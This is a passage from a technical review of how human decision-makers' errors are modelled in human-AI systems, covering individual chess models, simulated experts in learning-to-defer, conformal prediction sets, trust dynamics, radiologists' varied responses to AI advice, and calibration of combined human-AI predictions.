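| Games by the player | Representation | Skill-level model | Individual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Learned vector | 51.5% | 53.2% |
| 50 | Learned vector | 51.5% | 53.3% |
| 200 | Learned vector | 51.5% | 53.5% |
| 500 | Learned vector | 51.5% | 53.7% |
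| 1,000 | Separate model | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | Separate model | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | Separate model | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 40,000 | Separate model | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 20 games, the learned vector improves accuracy about as much as a separate model does with 5,000. When Tang and colleagues also retrained the network for each player, accuracy fell by about a quarter of a point with 20 games but rose by 0.3 points with 500, so keeping the network fixed helps when data are scarce. Separate models achieve the largest gains in the table, but only for people who have played tens of thousands of games.

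The figure of 20 games excludes the data from the prototype players. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, put this at around 2,500 games per prototype, and one of Tang and colleagues' set-ups used 1,100 prototypes. Without the prototype stage, adjusting a vector on 20 games improved on Maia-2 by less than half a point. A clinic with two readers or a bank with nine analysts has too few people to supply prototypes, unlike a chess platform.

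Sogliuzzo and colleagues skipped the prototype stage when they trained vectors for 16 chess champions, and average accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. It fell slightly for three of the champions. Tang and colleagues saw a similar gain without prototypes, so skipping that stage may explain the small improvement. The strongest players may also be harder to model individually, since McIlroy-Young and colleagues' early attempts with grandmasters brought smaller gains than their models of ordinary players.

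Move-matching counts a prediction as wrong even if the player might well have chosen that move on another day, and Tang and colleagues note that players do not always repeat their move when they meet the same position again. Sogliuzzo and colleagues therefore also compared the overall distribution of a model's moves with that of the player. Adding a search to the model brought the distributions closer but reduced move-matching to 26.3%. They caution that smoothing in their measure may account for part of the improvement. A rejector depends on predicting what a person will do on the case at hand, so a model that matches a person's behaviour only overall would be of little use to it.

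Most of what these models can predict comes from the position and the player's strength. Knowing who the player is adds two to five points. Maia-3, the model introduced in *Chessformer*, takes the position and the players' ratings as inputs, but not their identities, and *Matilda* (2026) describes it as the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. This suggests that in a human-AI system, a function of the features shared across people could capture much of the case-dependent error without individual models. The chess studies had no confusion-matrix baseline, so they don't show how either approach would compare with one.

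### The problem of simulated experts

The chess studies used data from real players, but they did not use the predictions to delegate or combine decisions. Many studies of delegation are limited because they simulate the people.

Simulated experts often make errors that depend only on the true class. Mozannar and Sontag, for example, tested their delegation method with a simulated expert who labels some of the ten CIFAR-10 classes perfectly and guesses at random on the others. An individual confusion matrix describes this expert exactly, with a 1 on the diagonal in the rows for the known classes and 0.1 in every entry of the other rows. Within a class, the expert is equally likely to err on every image, so a behaviour model can predict this expert well just by recognising the classes. Such a test cannot show whether behaviour models capture what a confusion matrix misses about real people.

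Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, criticise this method and offer a more demanding alternative. FiFAR is a dataset containing the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts on the same bank account applications that the DeCCaF experiment used. Their chances of error vary with the features of each application:

P(false alarm) = σ(β₀ − α × s(x)), and P(missed fraud) = σ(β₁ + α × s(x)).

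The function σ turns any number into a probability. The score s(x) is a weighted sum of the application's features and the alert model's score, scaled so that α alone controls how strongly errors depend on the application. β₀ and β₁ set the base rates of the two errors. An application with a high s(x) looks legitimate to the analyst, who then raises fewer false alarms but misses more fraud. Because the weights differ between analysts, one analyst can misjudge an application that another judges correctly. Some of the 50 analysts follow the alert model closely, some rely on only a few features, and some are especially likely to reject older customers wrongly.

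The nine simulated analysts in the DeCCaF experiment make errors that depend on the case, so the experiment tests something that class-level simulations cannot. But every analyst's errors follow the same simple formula, and everything that influences them is in the system's own records. Real analysts may telephone a customer, get tired or change their habits. The designers also chose how good the analysts were, setting each one's average cost close to the AI's and never above 70% of the cost of rejecting every alert. The savings in the experiment therefore depend partly on that choice.

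Recent papers still rely heavily on simulation. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), for example, simulates two or three experts, each with a different area of expertise, on standard image datasets.

In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) sort news stories into four classes with three simulated experts. Each expert is always right on two classes and guesses on the other two. In the hardest version, the experts' areas of knowledge change over time, but their errors still depend only on the class.

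Some of the 2026 work does include human labels. Dang and colleagues ran an additional test on CIFAR-10H, and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) included one alongside several tests with synthetic experts. In the second paper, each CIFAR-10H "expert" is a numbered slot filled by whichever workers labelled the image, so Expert 3 can be a different person on every image. The test therefore uses real human errors but cannot show whether a model has learned anything about an individual.

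Part of the explanation is a shortage of suitable data. To train and test a system that delegates to several people, researchers need many decisions from each identifiable person and everyone's answer on every test case. In 2023, Alves and colleagues knew of only two public datasets of real decisions suitable for training such systems. One has 4,374 chest X-rays with labels from 22 experts. The other has 1,471 tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language by 170 crowdworkers, who judged about 87 tweets each. Each simulated analyst in the DeCCaF experiment supplied more than 30 times as many decisions as each of these crowdworkers.

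## Does an error model still hold once people see the AI's advice?

The error rates used so far come from people who answered without seeing the AI's prediction. In assistance, that prediction can turn a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. The person's error rate with advice is

P(wrong with advice) = (1 − p) × a + p × b.

Here p is the person's error rate without advice, a is the chance that advice leads them to a wrong answer when they would have been right without it, and b is the chance that they are still wrong with advice when they would have been wrong without it.

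Suppose readers A and B each misread 20% of an equal mix of diseased and healthy scans without advice. If advice turns 2% of A's correct answers into errors and leaves half of A's errors in place, A's error rate falls to 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 11.6%. If it turns 15% of B's correct answers into errors and leaves 70% of B's errors in place, B's error rate rises to 26%. A confusion matrix measured without advice gives the error rate for each class, but not how often advice causes new errors or leaves old ones in place.

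### Choosing from a short list

Restricting what people can do with the AI's advice can make its effect more predictable. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) have the AI produce a short list of classes, called a prediction set, from which the person must choose, so the person doesn't have to judge when to trust the AI.

Conformal prediction makes lists of classes that contain the true class at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The system takes calibration cases with known answers and records the probability that the AI gave to the true class in each one. It then sets a cut-off that 95% of those probabilities reach. For a new case, the list contains every class whose probability reaches the cut-off, so about 95% of lists will include the true class. The list tends to contain one class when the AI is confident and more when it is unsure.

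A lower cut-off makes the lists longer and the choice harder. A higher one makes them shorter, but they omit the true class more often, and the person is then certain to be wrong. To find the best cut-off, the designer needs to know how often people would choose correctly from lists they have never seen. Straitouri and colleagues estimate this from the unaided confusion matrix. If the list S contains the true class y,

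P(right | y, S) = C[y,y] ÷ (the sum of C[y,k] over all classes k in S).

Suppose people label wolves "wolf" 50% of the time, "dog" 40% and "cat" 10%. If they can choose only between "wolf" and "dog", they should be right 0.5 ÷ 0.9 = 56% of the time. If they can choose only between "wolf" and "cat", they should be right 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 83% of the time. Removing the most common wrong answer helps far more than removing an unlikely one.

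The formula is a multinomial logit, a standard economic model of choice, in which the appeal of each option is the logarithm of its matrix entry. It assumes that removing one option leaves the relative popularity of the others unchanged, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The assumption fails if everyone who would have called the wolf a cat switches to "dog" once "cat" is gone. Accuracy then stays at 50% instead of rising to 56% as the formula predicts. Straitouri and colleagues simulated violations like this and found that people could benefit from the lists even when the violations were strong.

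They apply the formula to a set of cases, count every case whose list omits the true class as an error, and choose the cut-off with the highest average accuracy. On CIFAR-10H, where people alone were right 94.7% of the time, they tried three AI models with accuracies of 92.8%, 94.4% and 96.4%. People's estimated accuracy with the lists was 98.7%, 98.9% and 99.0%. These estimates came from simulated people, not real ones using the lists. The simulated people chose according to the same formula that had selected the cut-off, so the test could not show whether the formula describes real choices.

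### The lists in front of real people

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, collected 194,407 choices from 2,751 people who classified 1,200 ImageNet-16H images at the third noise level. The study covered every list that the method could produce for each image. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the AI was right 84.8% of the time.

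In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) used these choices to check the matrix-based formula. The formula tended to overestimate people's accuracy, but its predictions followed the same general trend as real accuracy when the cut-off changed.

If people and the AI find the same images hard, one would expect the average confusion matrix to overestimate people's accuracy. Suppose people are right on 95% of easy images and 57% of hard ones, which averages 76% if there are equal numbers of each. The AI is confident about the easy images and lists only one class, so people's skill matters only on the hard ones. If the list for a hard image removes half of the usual wrong answers, the average matrix predicts an accuracy of 0.76 ÷ 0.88 = 86%, while the error rate for hard images gives 0.57 ÷ 0.785 = 73%. Straitouri and colleagues also experimented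 with separate rates for different levels of difficulty, which should reduce this problem.

Overestimating accuracy equally at every cut-off would not change which one looks best. But Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that cut-offs learned from people's actual choices gave significantly higher accuracy than the one selected with the matrix. They show the gap in a graph but don't give a number.

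Their method tries cut-offs on successive cases and discards those under which people do worse, without using a model of human error. With 120 calibration images there are 120 possible cut-offs, too many to test efficiently one at a time. The researchers therefore assume that someone who finds the right class in a list would also have found it in any shorter list that still contained it, and that someone who misses it in a list would also have missed it in a longer one. Each answer then settles the outcome for at least half of the cut-offs still without a result, so about seven answers can cover all 120.

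No experiment can verify this assumption for an individual choice, because nobody can see the same image afresh with two different lists. On average, though, people were more accurate with shorter lists, except on easy images, where they were nearly always right anyway. The method also worked well when the researchers broke the assumption by shuffling the recorded outcomes for every image. The cut-off it found was only 3.8% less accurate than the best one.

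In a more lenient version, people could answer "Other" and pick a class from outside the list. They did worse across the whole range of competitive cut-offs. They found the right answer outside the list less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was on it. The matrix-based formula also can't be used for the lenient version, because a confusion matrix doesn't show how often someone will reject a list.

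De Toni and colleagues use the matrix to build each list directly, without a cut-off. Conformal lists always take classes in the AI's order of probability, which can be a mistake. In one of their examples, the AI gives three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. When the truth is class 1, people guess at random. When it is class 2 or 3, they are right 60% of the time and otherwise answer class 1. The best conformal list contains all three classes and gives 49% accuracy. Leaving out class 1, which the AI ranks first, raises accuracy to 60%, because people never confuse classes 2 and 3.

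No efficient method can find the best list in every case, or even come close in general (the problem is NP-hard), but a simple method that adds one class at a time matched an exhaustive search in the experiments. On ImageNet-16H at the highest noise level, simulated people were 87.4% accurate with its lists and 86.0% accurate with the best conformal lists. At the lowest noise level, there was no difference. The people were simulated from the same matrix used to build the lists, so the 1.4-point gain could shrink or disappear with real people.

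Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, extend the idea to teams, using the AI's list to choose whose answers to count on each image. They also rely on simulation, using recorded labels from CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H.

### Trust as a hidden state

When people are free to ignore the AI, predicting their errors requires a model of reliance, meaning how readily they adopt its answer. Steyvers and Kumar report that reliance depends on the person's confidence, the AI's stated confidence and the AI's overall performance. Even without feedback, people can adjust their reliance by watching how the AI does on cases where they are sure of the answer, so the same advice on the same case may affect them differently later.

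Experience with an AI on one task can also affect how much people rely on it for another. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 611 people to predict how much water two fictional crops needed, or to delegate the prediction to an AI. Participants received a helpful rule for the easier crop but had to work out their own for the harder one. When the AI made systematic errors on the harder crop, people delegated the easier one less, even though the AI's predictions for it were still the best possible. Errors on the easier crop could increase delegation of the harder one.

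Hidden-state models represent this history as a level of trust that the system can't observe directly but can infer from behaviour. *When To Seek Help* (2024) models a person who supervises a robot and whose trust in it is either high or low. The probability that the person relies on the robot depends on their trust and the difficulty of the task. After each attempt, their trust may change, with a probability that depends on its current level, the difficulty, what the robot did and the outcome.

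Suppose a reader at the clinic accepts the AI's answer 90% of the time when trust is high and 40% when it is low, and both levels are equally likely at first. The predicted chance of acceptance is 0.65. The reader accepts an answer, which raises the probability of high trust to 0.45 ÷ 0.65 = 0.69, but the answer proves wrong. If half of high-trust readers drop to low trust after such an error and low-trust readers stay as they are, the probability of high trust falls to 0.35. The predicted chance of accepting the next answer is then about 0.57.

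Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, add the person's self-confidence, also high or low, as a second hidden state. They trained and validated the model on data from 340 participants and found that it captured how reliance varied across all four combinations of trust and self-confidence. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, use a similar approach to study how a decision's stakes and a person's experience with the AI influence trust.

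A model of reliance is not enough to predict errors. If a person adopts the AI's answer, they are wrong whenever the AI is. If they keep their own, predicting errors also requires an estimate of how often that answer is wrong. A model of people's errors without AI advice can provide an estimate, but it is probably too high, since people tend to keep their own answer when they feel sure of it.

### Learning types of decision-maker from a population

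A hidden-state model with one set of probabilities describes an average person whose trust moves up and down. Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues (2024), in *Mix and Match*, instead learn several types of decision-maker from many people's aided decisions. Each type begins with its own judgement, which depends on the features of the case. It averages its confidence that the AI is right with the AI's stated confidence, then works out the expected value of accepting and of rejecting the recommendation, given a penalty for being wrong. The probability of accepting is

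P(accept) = exp(δ × U_accept) ÷ (exp(δ × U_accept) + exp(δ × U_reject)).

U_accept and U_reject are the expected values of accepting and rejecting the advice, and δ is how sharply a type responds to the difference between them. Each type has its own penalty, δ and weights for the initial judgement. The algorithm alternates between estimating which types produced each decision and re-estimating the types, much as the Dawid-Skene algorithm alternates between estimating the true classes and the confusion matrices.

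Lu and colleagues tested the model on three datasets in which laypeople judged whether a borrower would default, whether a patient had diabetes or whether someone earned more than $50,000. They compared it with four standard machine-learning methods and two models of how an average person uses advice, one of which assumes that people weigh gains and losses using distorted probabilities. The log loss in the table measures how well a model's predicted probabilities matched people's decisions. Lower is better, and a model that gave every decision a 50% chance would score 0.693.

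| Task | Accuracy, Mix and Match | Accuracy, best alternative | Accuracy, average person weighing gains and losses | Log loss, Mix and Match | Log loss, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default | 63.2% | 64.6% | 61.1% | 0.491 | 0.515 |
| Diabetes | 77.0% | 75.4% | 63.3% | 0.413 | 0.446 |
| Income | 80.5% | 82.6% | 75.8% | 0.656 | 0.704 |

Mix and Match gave the best probabilities on all three tasks but the most accurate predictions only on diabetes. Its lead over the average-person model may not come from having several types, because the two models also represent a person's own judgement differently. Lu and colleagues tested two to six types but didn't test a single type, which would have isolated the effect of having several.

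The diabetes and income tasks each had two types. The larger type, 74% of the population in one task and 87% in the other, had a higher penalty for wrong decisions and responded more sharply to differences in value. The smaller type was more willing to accept a recommendation that was probably wrong. The loan task had three types of similar size.

The matching step estimates the mix of types for a new decision from similar cases and recommendations in the training data, not from the person's record. The model therefore makes the same prediction for two people who see the same loan application and the same advice, even if one of them has rejected the last 50 recommendations. Lu and colleagues match decisions rather than people because one person may decide in different ways on different tasks. A system that has records of its users' past decisions could match on those too, as the community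 model of Venanzi and colleagues does for labels given without AI advice.

The model in *Decoding AI's Nudge* also predicted real decisions better than several alternatives. The paper found that people with different cognitive styles responded differently to AI assistance.

### How differently radiologists respond

The best evidence on trained professionals comes from *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, a *Nature Medicine* study that tested 140 radiologists with and without AI assistance. The study covered 324 patient cases and 15 conditions visible on chest X-rays, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Artificial intelligence unpredictably impacts radiologist performance*. Before starting, the radiologists received training on the AI and saw examples of its predictions.

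The AI's effect varied substantially between radiologists. In Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?*, one of the senior researchers says that "some are helped while others are hurt by it". The researchers estimated the range of effects with an empirical Bayes method, which, like partial pooling, pulls noisy individual estimates towards the group average, so the variation is less likely to be just chance.

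Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict which radiologists would benefit from the AI's advice. Radiologists who performed worse alone did not consistently gain more either. A hospital therefore can't use a radiologist's CV or unaided score to work out their error rate when they see the advice.

A hospital that wants to measure how much AI advice helps its own readers should use separate cases to assess their unaided skill and their improvement. If the same cases are used for both, a reader who was unlucky on the unaided cases will look weak and then seem to improve with advice, even if the advice does nothing.

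Differences like these also complicate delegation if the system can send advice along with a case. Suppose one expert errs on 10% of cases alone and 9% with advice, while another errs on 15% alone and 5% with advice. The first expert is the better choice if neither receives advice, but the second is better if both can. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) derives the optimal rule. For each expert, the system finds the advice, or no advice, that gives the lowest expected error plus cost. It then chooses the expert with the lowest total.

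They estimate these errors with the formula from the start of this section, using one expert's unaided answers as the reference. If the reference errs on 20% of cases, and an expert with advice errs on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, the expert's error rate with advice is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. Whether the reference erred is known for every training case, so cases without advice still improve the estimate. When all the advice was available in training, the method had the lowest average loss on two datasets at every price of advice they tried. The method assumes that the same expert can answer a case both with and without advice, but a person who has already judged a scan may remember their answer.

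### Where unaided error rates still apply

A matrix measured without advice can still be useful once people see the AI's predictions, because it still describes any answer a reader records before the prediction appears. Suppose Reader A records "disease", then sees that the AI gives a 0.25 probability of disease and changes the answer to "no disease". The system can still combine A's first answer with the AI's prediction, using A's own matrix, and get the same 0.475 as before.

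Using the final answer instead would count the AI's evidence twice. If an AI is right on 80% of both diseased and healthy scans and a reader copies it, the reader's confusion matrix with advice also shows 80% sensitivity and specificity. When the AI gives a 0.80 probability of disease and the reader agrees, the formula multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by another factor of four and returns 0.94. The correct probability is still 0.80, because the reader has added no information.

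Unaided error rates also apply in delegation if the person receives the case without the AI's prediction. But a rejector sends people only some cases, often those on which the AI is unsure, so error rates measured on all cases may be too low for these. Someone who knows how the system works can also infer from the referral that the AI was unsure.

People's unaided answers can help predict the effects of advice. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) use them to estimate how often a list makes someone wrong who would have been right alone. They assume that shortening a list never hurts as long as it still contains the true class, so this harm occurs only when the list omits the true class. For example, if the lists omit it for 50 of 1,000 images, and people alone classify 20 of those 50 correctly,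 the harm rate is 2%, which can be calculated without anyone using the lists. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption can't be verified, but it lets a designer cap the harm before deployment. Using data from two studies of real people, they found that a tighter cap on harm reduced accuracy.

*Who Should I Trust* (2023) uses a model of a person's unaided decisions to improve how they rely on the AI. It fits a decision tree to the person's past decisions and lets them correct the rules. The system then estimates how likely the person is to be right on the current case, so it can encourage them to trust the AI when the AI is more likely to be right than they are.

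A model trained on decisions made with AI advice can also predict how people decide without it. Lu and colleagues trained Mix and Match only on decisions made with advice, then used it to predict how people would judge loan and diabetes cases alone. It was nearly as accurate as models trained on unaided decisions, and more accurate when those models had few decisions to train on. An organisation whose staff already work with an AI may therefore be able to estimate how well they would judge cases alone without switching the AI off.

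A confusion matrix may stop being valid even if people answer before seeing the AI's advice. People who know that advice is coming may put less effort into their first answer, and working with an AI for months may change how they judge cases alone. Steyvers and Kumar say little is known about how people's beliefs about AI change over the long term. A clinic could check for changes by occasionally giving readers scans without an AI prediction and comparing their error rates with those in the original matrix.

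## What has to be calibrated in each approach?

The combination formula needs both an accurate confusion matrix and the AI's probability for each class. Neural networks tend to give probabilities that are too extreme, so these have to be calibrated first. For the photograph of a bear that a person labelled "dog", the AI's raw probability for "bear" was 0.86. Kerrigan and colleagues lowered it to 0.78 before combining it with the person's label.

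### Temperature scaling

They made this adjustment with temperature scaling, a method that corrects all of an AI's probabilities with a single number T, the temperature. If m[y] is the AI's raw probability for class y,

adjusted probability of y = m[y]^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of m[k]^(1/T) over all classes k).

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, which suits an overconfident AI, and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. The order of the classes never changes, so the AI's answers and accuracy stay the same. The designer chooses the temperature that makes the true classes most probable on a set of cases with known answers.

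The choice of T can still change the combination's accuracy. In the earlier example, the AI's confidence is 90% on half the scans and 60% on the other half, and readers are right on 80% of both diseased and healthy scans. A reader's answer multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by four, so a reader who disagrees with the AI overrules it only when the AI's confidence is below 80%.

| Temperature | AI's confidence, first half | AI's confidence, second half | Whose answer wins a disagreement | AI's accuracy | Combined accuracy |
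|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9998 | 0.84 | Always the AI's | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | The AI's on the first half, the reader's on the second | 75% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 | Always the reader's | 75% | 80% |

Kerrigan and colleagues found this pattern with real labels on both of their datasets. At low temperatures the combination's error rate approached the AI's, and at high temperatures it approached the person's. Their fitted temperature gave a lower error rate than either extreme.

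### Two theorems about the combination

Their first theorem describes this dependence on confidence. For a case of true class y that the person labels h, it defines a confidence ratio for the AI, r_m = m[y] ÷ (1 − m[y]), and one for the person, r_h = C[y,h] ÷ (1 − C[y,h]). Then

accuracy of the combination ≥ P(r_m × r_h ≥ 1).

For the clinic's shared matrix, r_h is 4 when the reader is right, so the combination is also right if the AI gives the true class a probability above 0.20. When the reader is wrong, r_h is 0.25 and that probability must be above 0.80. An AI whose probabilities never exceed 0.80 therefore cannot correct a reader's mistakes, even if it is often right.

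The theorem needs a condition that the paper leaves out. Its proof assumes that the probabilities of a given label, summed over the true classes, total at most one. This holds for the shared matrix (0.80 + 0.20) but not for Reader A, who answers "disease" for 95% of diseased scans and 35% of healthy ones. Suppose the AI gives a diseased scan a 0.10 probability of disease and A answers "disease". The AI's ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.11 and A's is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. Their product is 2.1, so the case counts as correct under the theorem. But the combination formula multiplies the AI's odds by only 0.95 ÷ 0.35 = 2.7, and the combined answer is "no disease". A more detailed inequality in the same proof avoids the problem by comparing the true class only with its strongest rivals. It also supports the conclusion that the combination's accuracy depends on the AI's confidence as well as on how often the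 AI is right.

The second theorem concerns the two estimates that go into the formula. If conditional independence holds, the average error in the product C[y,h] × P(y | m) is at most

(the sum of the errors in all entries of the matrix) + (the AI's calibration error, added up over the classes).

The proof uses the fact that, for numbers between 0 and 1, two products differ by no more than the sum of the differences between their factors. If the true values are 0.80 and 0.25 and the estimates are 0.75 and 0.30, the products are 0.200 and 0.225. They differ by 0.025, which is within the limit of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. Enough labelled cases can make the error in the confusion matrix arbitrarily small. The calibration error may not shrink with more data, because a single temperature may be unable to correct the AI's probabilities however much data it is fitted on.

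### How well calibrated is the combination?

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Kerrigan and colleagues sorted the test cases by confidence into 15 groups of equal size, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. On CIFAR-10H, the human-AI combination was better calibrated than the AI alone for all four AI models. For ResNet-110, for example, temperature scaling reduced the AI's ECE from 5.23 to 2.99 percentage points, and the combination's ECE was 1.76.

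The results on ImageNet-16H depended on the noise. The table shows those for the VGG-19 model.

| Noise level | AI's ECE, raw | AI's ECE, after scaling | Combination's ECE | Combined error rate, raw AI | Combined error rate, scaled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 8.54 | 7.15 | 4.01 | 7.52% | 6.03% |
| Second | 8.96 | 7.26 | 4.56 | 9.02% | 7.89% |
| Third | 9.76 | 7.24 | 6.07 | 12.59% | 11.62% |
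| Highest | 11.81 | 7.29 | 8.46 | 19.45% | 19.63% |

At the highest noise level, adding the person's label made the probabilities less reliable than the AI's own. With GoogLeNet, this happened at the two highest levels (5.98 against 5.34, and 7.98 against 6.54). The combination was still more accurate than the AI alone in all of these conditions, so it would be the better choice for a system that only needs an answer, but not for one that uses the probability itself.

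Scaling the AI's probabilities also helped less as the noise rose. With VGG-19, it lowered the combined error rate by 1.5 percentage points at the lowest noise level and made no clear difference at the highest. With GoogLeNet, the benefit fell from 1.3 points to 0.5. Noise also strengthened the dependence between people's labels and the AI's, so a failure of conditional independence could explain both patterns. A second round of temperature scaling, applied to the combined probabilities, reduced the ECE from 8.46 to 4.49 without changing any answers.

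### One temperature for each group of cases

A single temperature can calibrate an AI on average but leave it miscalibrated on particular kinds of cases. In *Take Expert Advice Judiciously*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2023) calibrated ResNet-110 on the whole CIFAR-10H dataset, but its confidence on pictures of cars remained about as unreliable as before. They then sorted the images into clusters of similar cases and fitted one temperature to each cluster, because these finer groups worked better than one temperature per class.

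Their system mixes delegation and combination. It consults the person only if the expected cost of an AI error exceeds the cost of asking. In some versions, it then merges the person's label with the AI's probabilities. The table shows ResNet-110's results when asking costs a tenth as much as an error. The last column gives the total cost over 5,000 test images, calculated from the reported accuracy and number of consultations.

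| Version | Times the system asked the person | Accuracy | Total cost, in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 877 | 94.4% | 368 |
| One temperature | 1,595 | 95.9% | 365 |
| One temperature per cluster | 1,563 | 95.75% | 369 |
| The same, merging the two answers with one confusion matrix | 1,563 | 96.0% | 356 |
| The same, with one confusion matrix per cluster | 1,563 | 96.24% | 344 |

Calibration raised accuracy by 1.5 points, mostly because it made the AI less confident and the system therefore asked for help almost twice as often. The extra questions cost about as much as the errors they prevented. Gupta and colleagues report that cluster temperatures improved accuracy at other prices, but at this price the clear savings came from merging the answers and from using a separate confusion matrix for the person in each cluster.

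The rule for asking may explain part of this. It compares the penalty for asking with the AI's chance of error, but leaves out the person's 5% error rate on the images. If the penalty equals 0.10 of an error and the person has a 0.05 chance of being wrong, the system should ask only when the AI's confidence is below 0.85. Under the paper's rule, the system asks whenever confidence is below 0.90.

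### The combination loses what the person knows about the case

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, under conditional independence, the combined probability stays calibrated for the groups of cases on which the AI is calibrated. It does not stay calibrated for the groups that the person can tell apart, so calibrating the AI more finely does not make the combination calibrated in every respect.

Suppose a reader knows whether each patient has symptoms and the AI does not. Half of the patients have symptoms. Of these, 60% have the disease, compared with 10% of the others. The AI cannot tell the scans apart, so it gives each a 0.35 probability of disease. The proof assumes that the reader's answers follow the true frequencies, so the reader answers "disease" for 60% of patients with symptoms and 10% of those without.

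| Patients the reader labels "disease" | Number out of 1,000 patients | Of these, diseased | Share diseased |
|---|---|---|---|
| With symptoms | 300 | 180 | 0.60 |
| Without symptoms | 50 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Together | 350 | 185 | 0.53 |

The formula returns 0.53 for all 350 patients. That is correct on average for patients with this AI output and this label, but wrong for each of the two groups that the reader could distinguish. The formula can't separate the groups because the reader reported only a label, not the probability they had in mind.

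No other way of merging the two outputs would solve this, because the label itself lacks the information. In a simulation by Nalisnick and colleagues, the best possible merging rule had an ECE of zero within the AI's groups. Within the person's groups, its ECE was 9 percentage points when the person's and the AI's information overlapped and 14 when it was independent. They suggest either asking the person several times and using the spread of the answers, or calibrating the AI on the groups that the person distinguishes, which requires recording what defines those groups.

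### When the best-calibrated AI is not the best partner

The proof that the combination keeps the AI's calibration also depends on conditional independence. The more finely an AI is calibrated, the more likely the formula is to count the same evidence twice.

This is probably why the best-calibrated AI never gave the best combination on ImageNet-16H. Nalisnick and colleagues varied the AI's calibration by applying a range of temperatures to VGG-19 at the lowest noise level. The result held for the combination's accuracy, its calibration and the probability it gave to the true classes. The trend on CIFAR-10H was similar.

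This result and the 2021 finding, which came partly from the same AI model and images, can both be true. Kerrigan and colleagues showed in 2021 that a fitted temperature works better than one that is much too high or much too low. The 2026 result is that the best temperature for the combination differs from the one that best calibrates the AI alone. A designer can therefore start from the fitted temperature and adjust it by checking how the combination performs on cases with known answers. People's labels were still very useful in these experiments, despite the overlap in information, because the AI was far from using everything in the picture.

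On the HAM10000 skin lesion dataset, the best-calibrated version of the AI worked best with a simulated person who saw only the patient's details. When the person also saw the image, the third-best calibrated version worked best. When the person was a copy of the AI looking at the same image, the worst-calibrated version gave the highest accuracy. That version was probably the most overconfident, because a redundant label never changes the prediction of an AI that is nearly certain of everything.

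These results did not require the simulated people to be well calibrated. Nalisnick and colleagues altered the labels in seven ways, making them noisier or biased towards one diagnosis, and their prediction about whether the best-calibrated AI would be the best partner held in 55 of 56 comparisons.

If the person and the AI share most of their information, a designer can also replace the formula with a model trained on past pairs of AI outputs and human labels. Such a model can learn that a human label adds little information once the AI's output is known. The confusion matrix cannot show this because it describes only the person's errors.

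### What the rejector has to know

Delegation needs a calibrated estimate, made by the rejector, of the person's chance of being right. The answer always comes from either the person or the AI, with that party's calibration. Because delegation does not merge any evidence, it cannot count evidence twice.

Calibration on average is not enough, as the example of Reader A showed. A rejector that estimates A's chance of being right at 0.725 for every scan is perfectly calibrated over all scans, but it never sends A the clear ones, which causes about 8 extra errors per 100 scans.

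Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a calibrated rejector makes the fewest possible errors if and only if none of its groups mixes cases where the person is better with cases where the AI is better. The groups need not be any finer than that. If A's accuracy on clear scans varied between 0.85 and 0.97 depending on the scanner, the rejector could ignore the scanner, because A would beat the AI either way. But the more specialised a person's skill, the more often the better choice switches between similar cases, and the finer the groups have to be.

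The rejector also needs the AI's confidence, because it compares that with the person's chance of being right. Most systems estimate the person's chance from the features of the case alone. Nalisnick and colleagues recommend adding the AI's output as an input to that estimate, which automatically separates cases with different AI probabilities.

Finer groups cannot solve the problem of information that only the person has. Suppose the AI is 75% sure about a set of scans that look identical to the system. The reader has treated half of these patients before and is right about 95% of them, but only 60% of the others. The reader's average is 77.5%, so the best available rule sends all the scans to the reader. An ideal rule would send only the familiar patients to the reader, leave the rest to the AI, and reach 85%, but no rejector can follow it without knowing which patients are familiar.

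The loss disappears if the hidden information never changes whether the reader or the model is more accurate. If the reader had been right about 80% of the unfamiliar patients, the ideal rule would also have sent everyone to the reader. The clinic could also record who has treated whom, so that the rejector can use that information.

Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that combination works better than delegation when there is a lot of hidden information. The person's label reflects that information on each case, whereas a rejector has to route the case before the person has looked at it. However, combination requires the person to label every case, which delegation is meant to avoid.

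### Training methods that misstate the person's chance of being right

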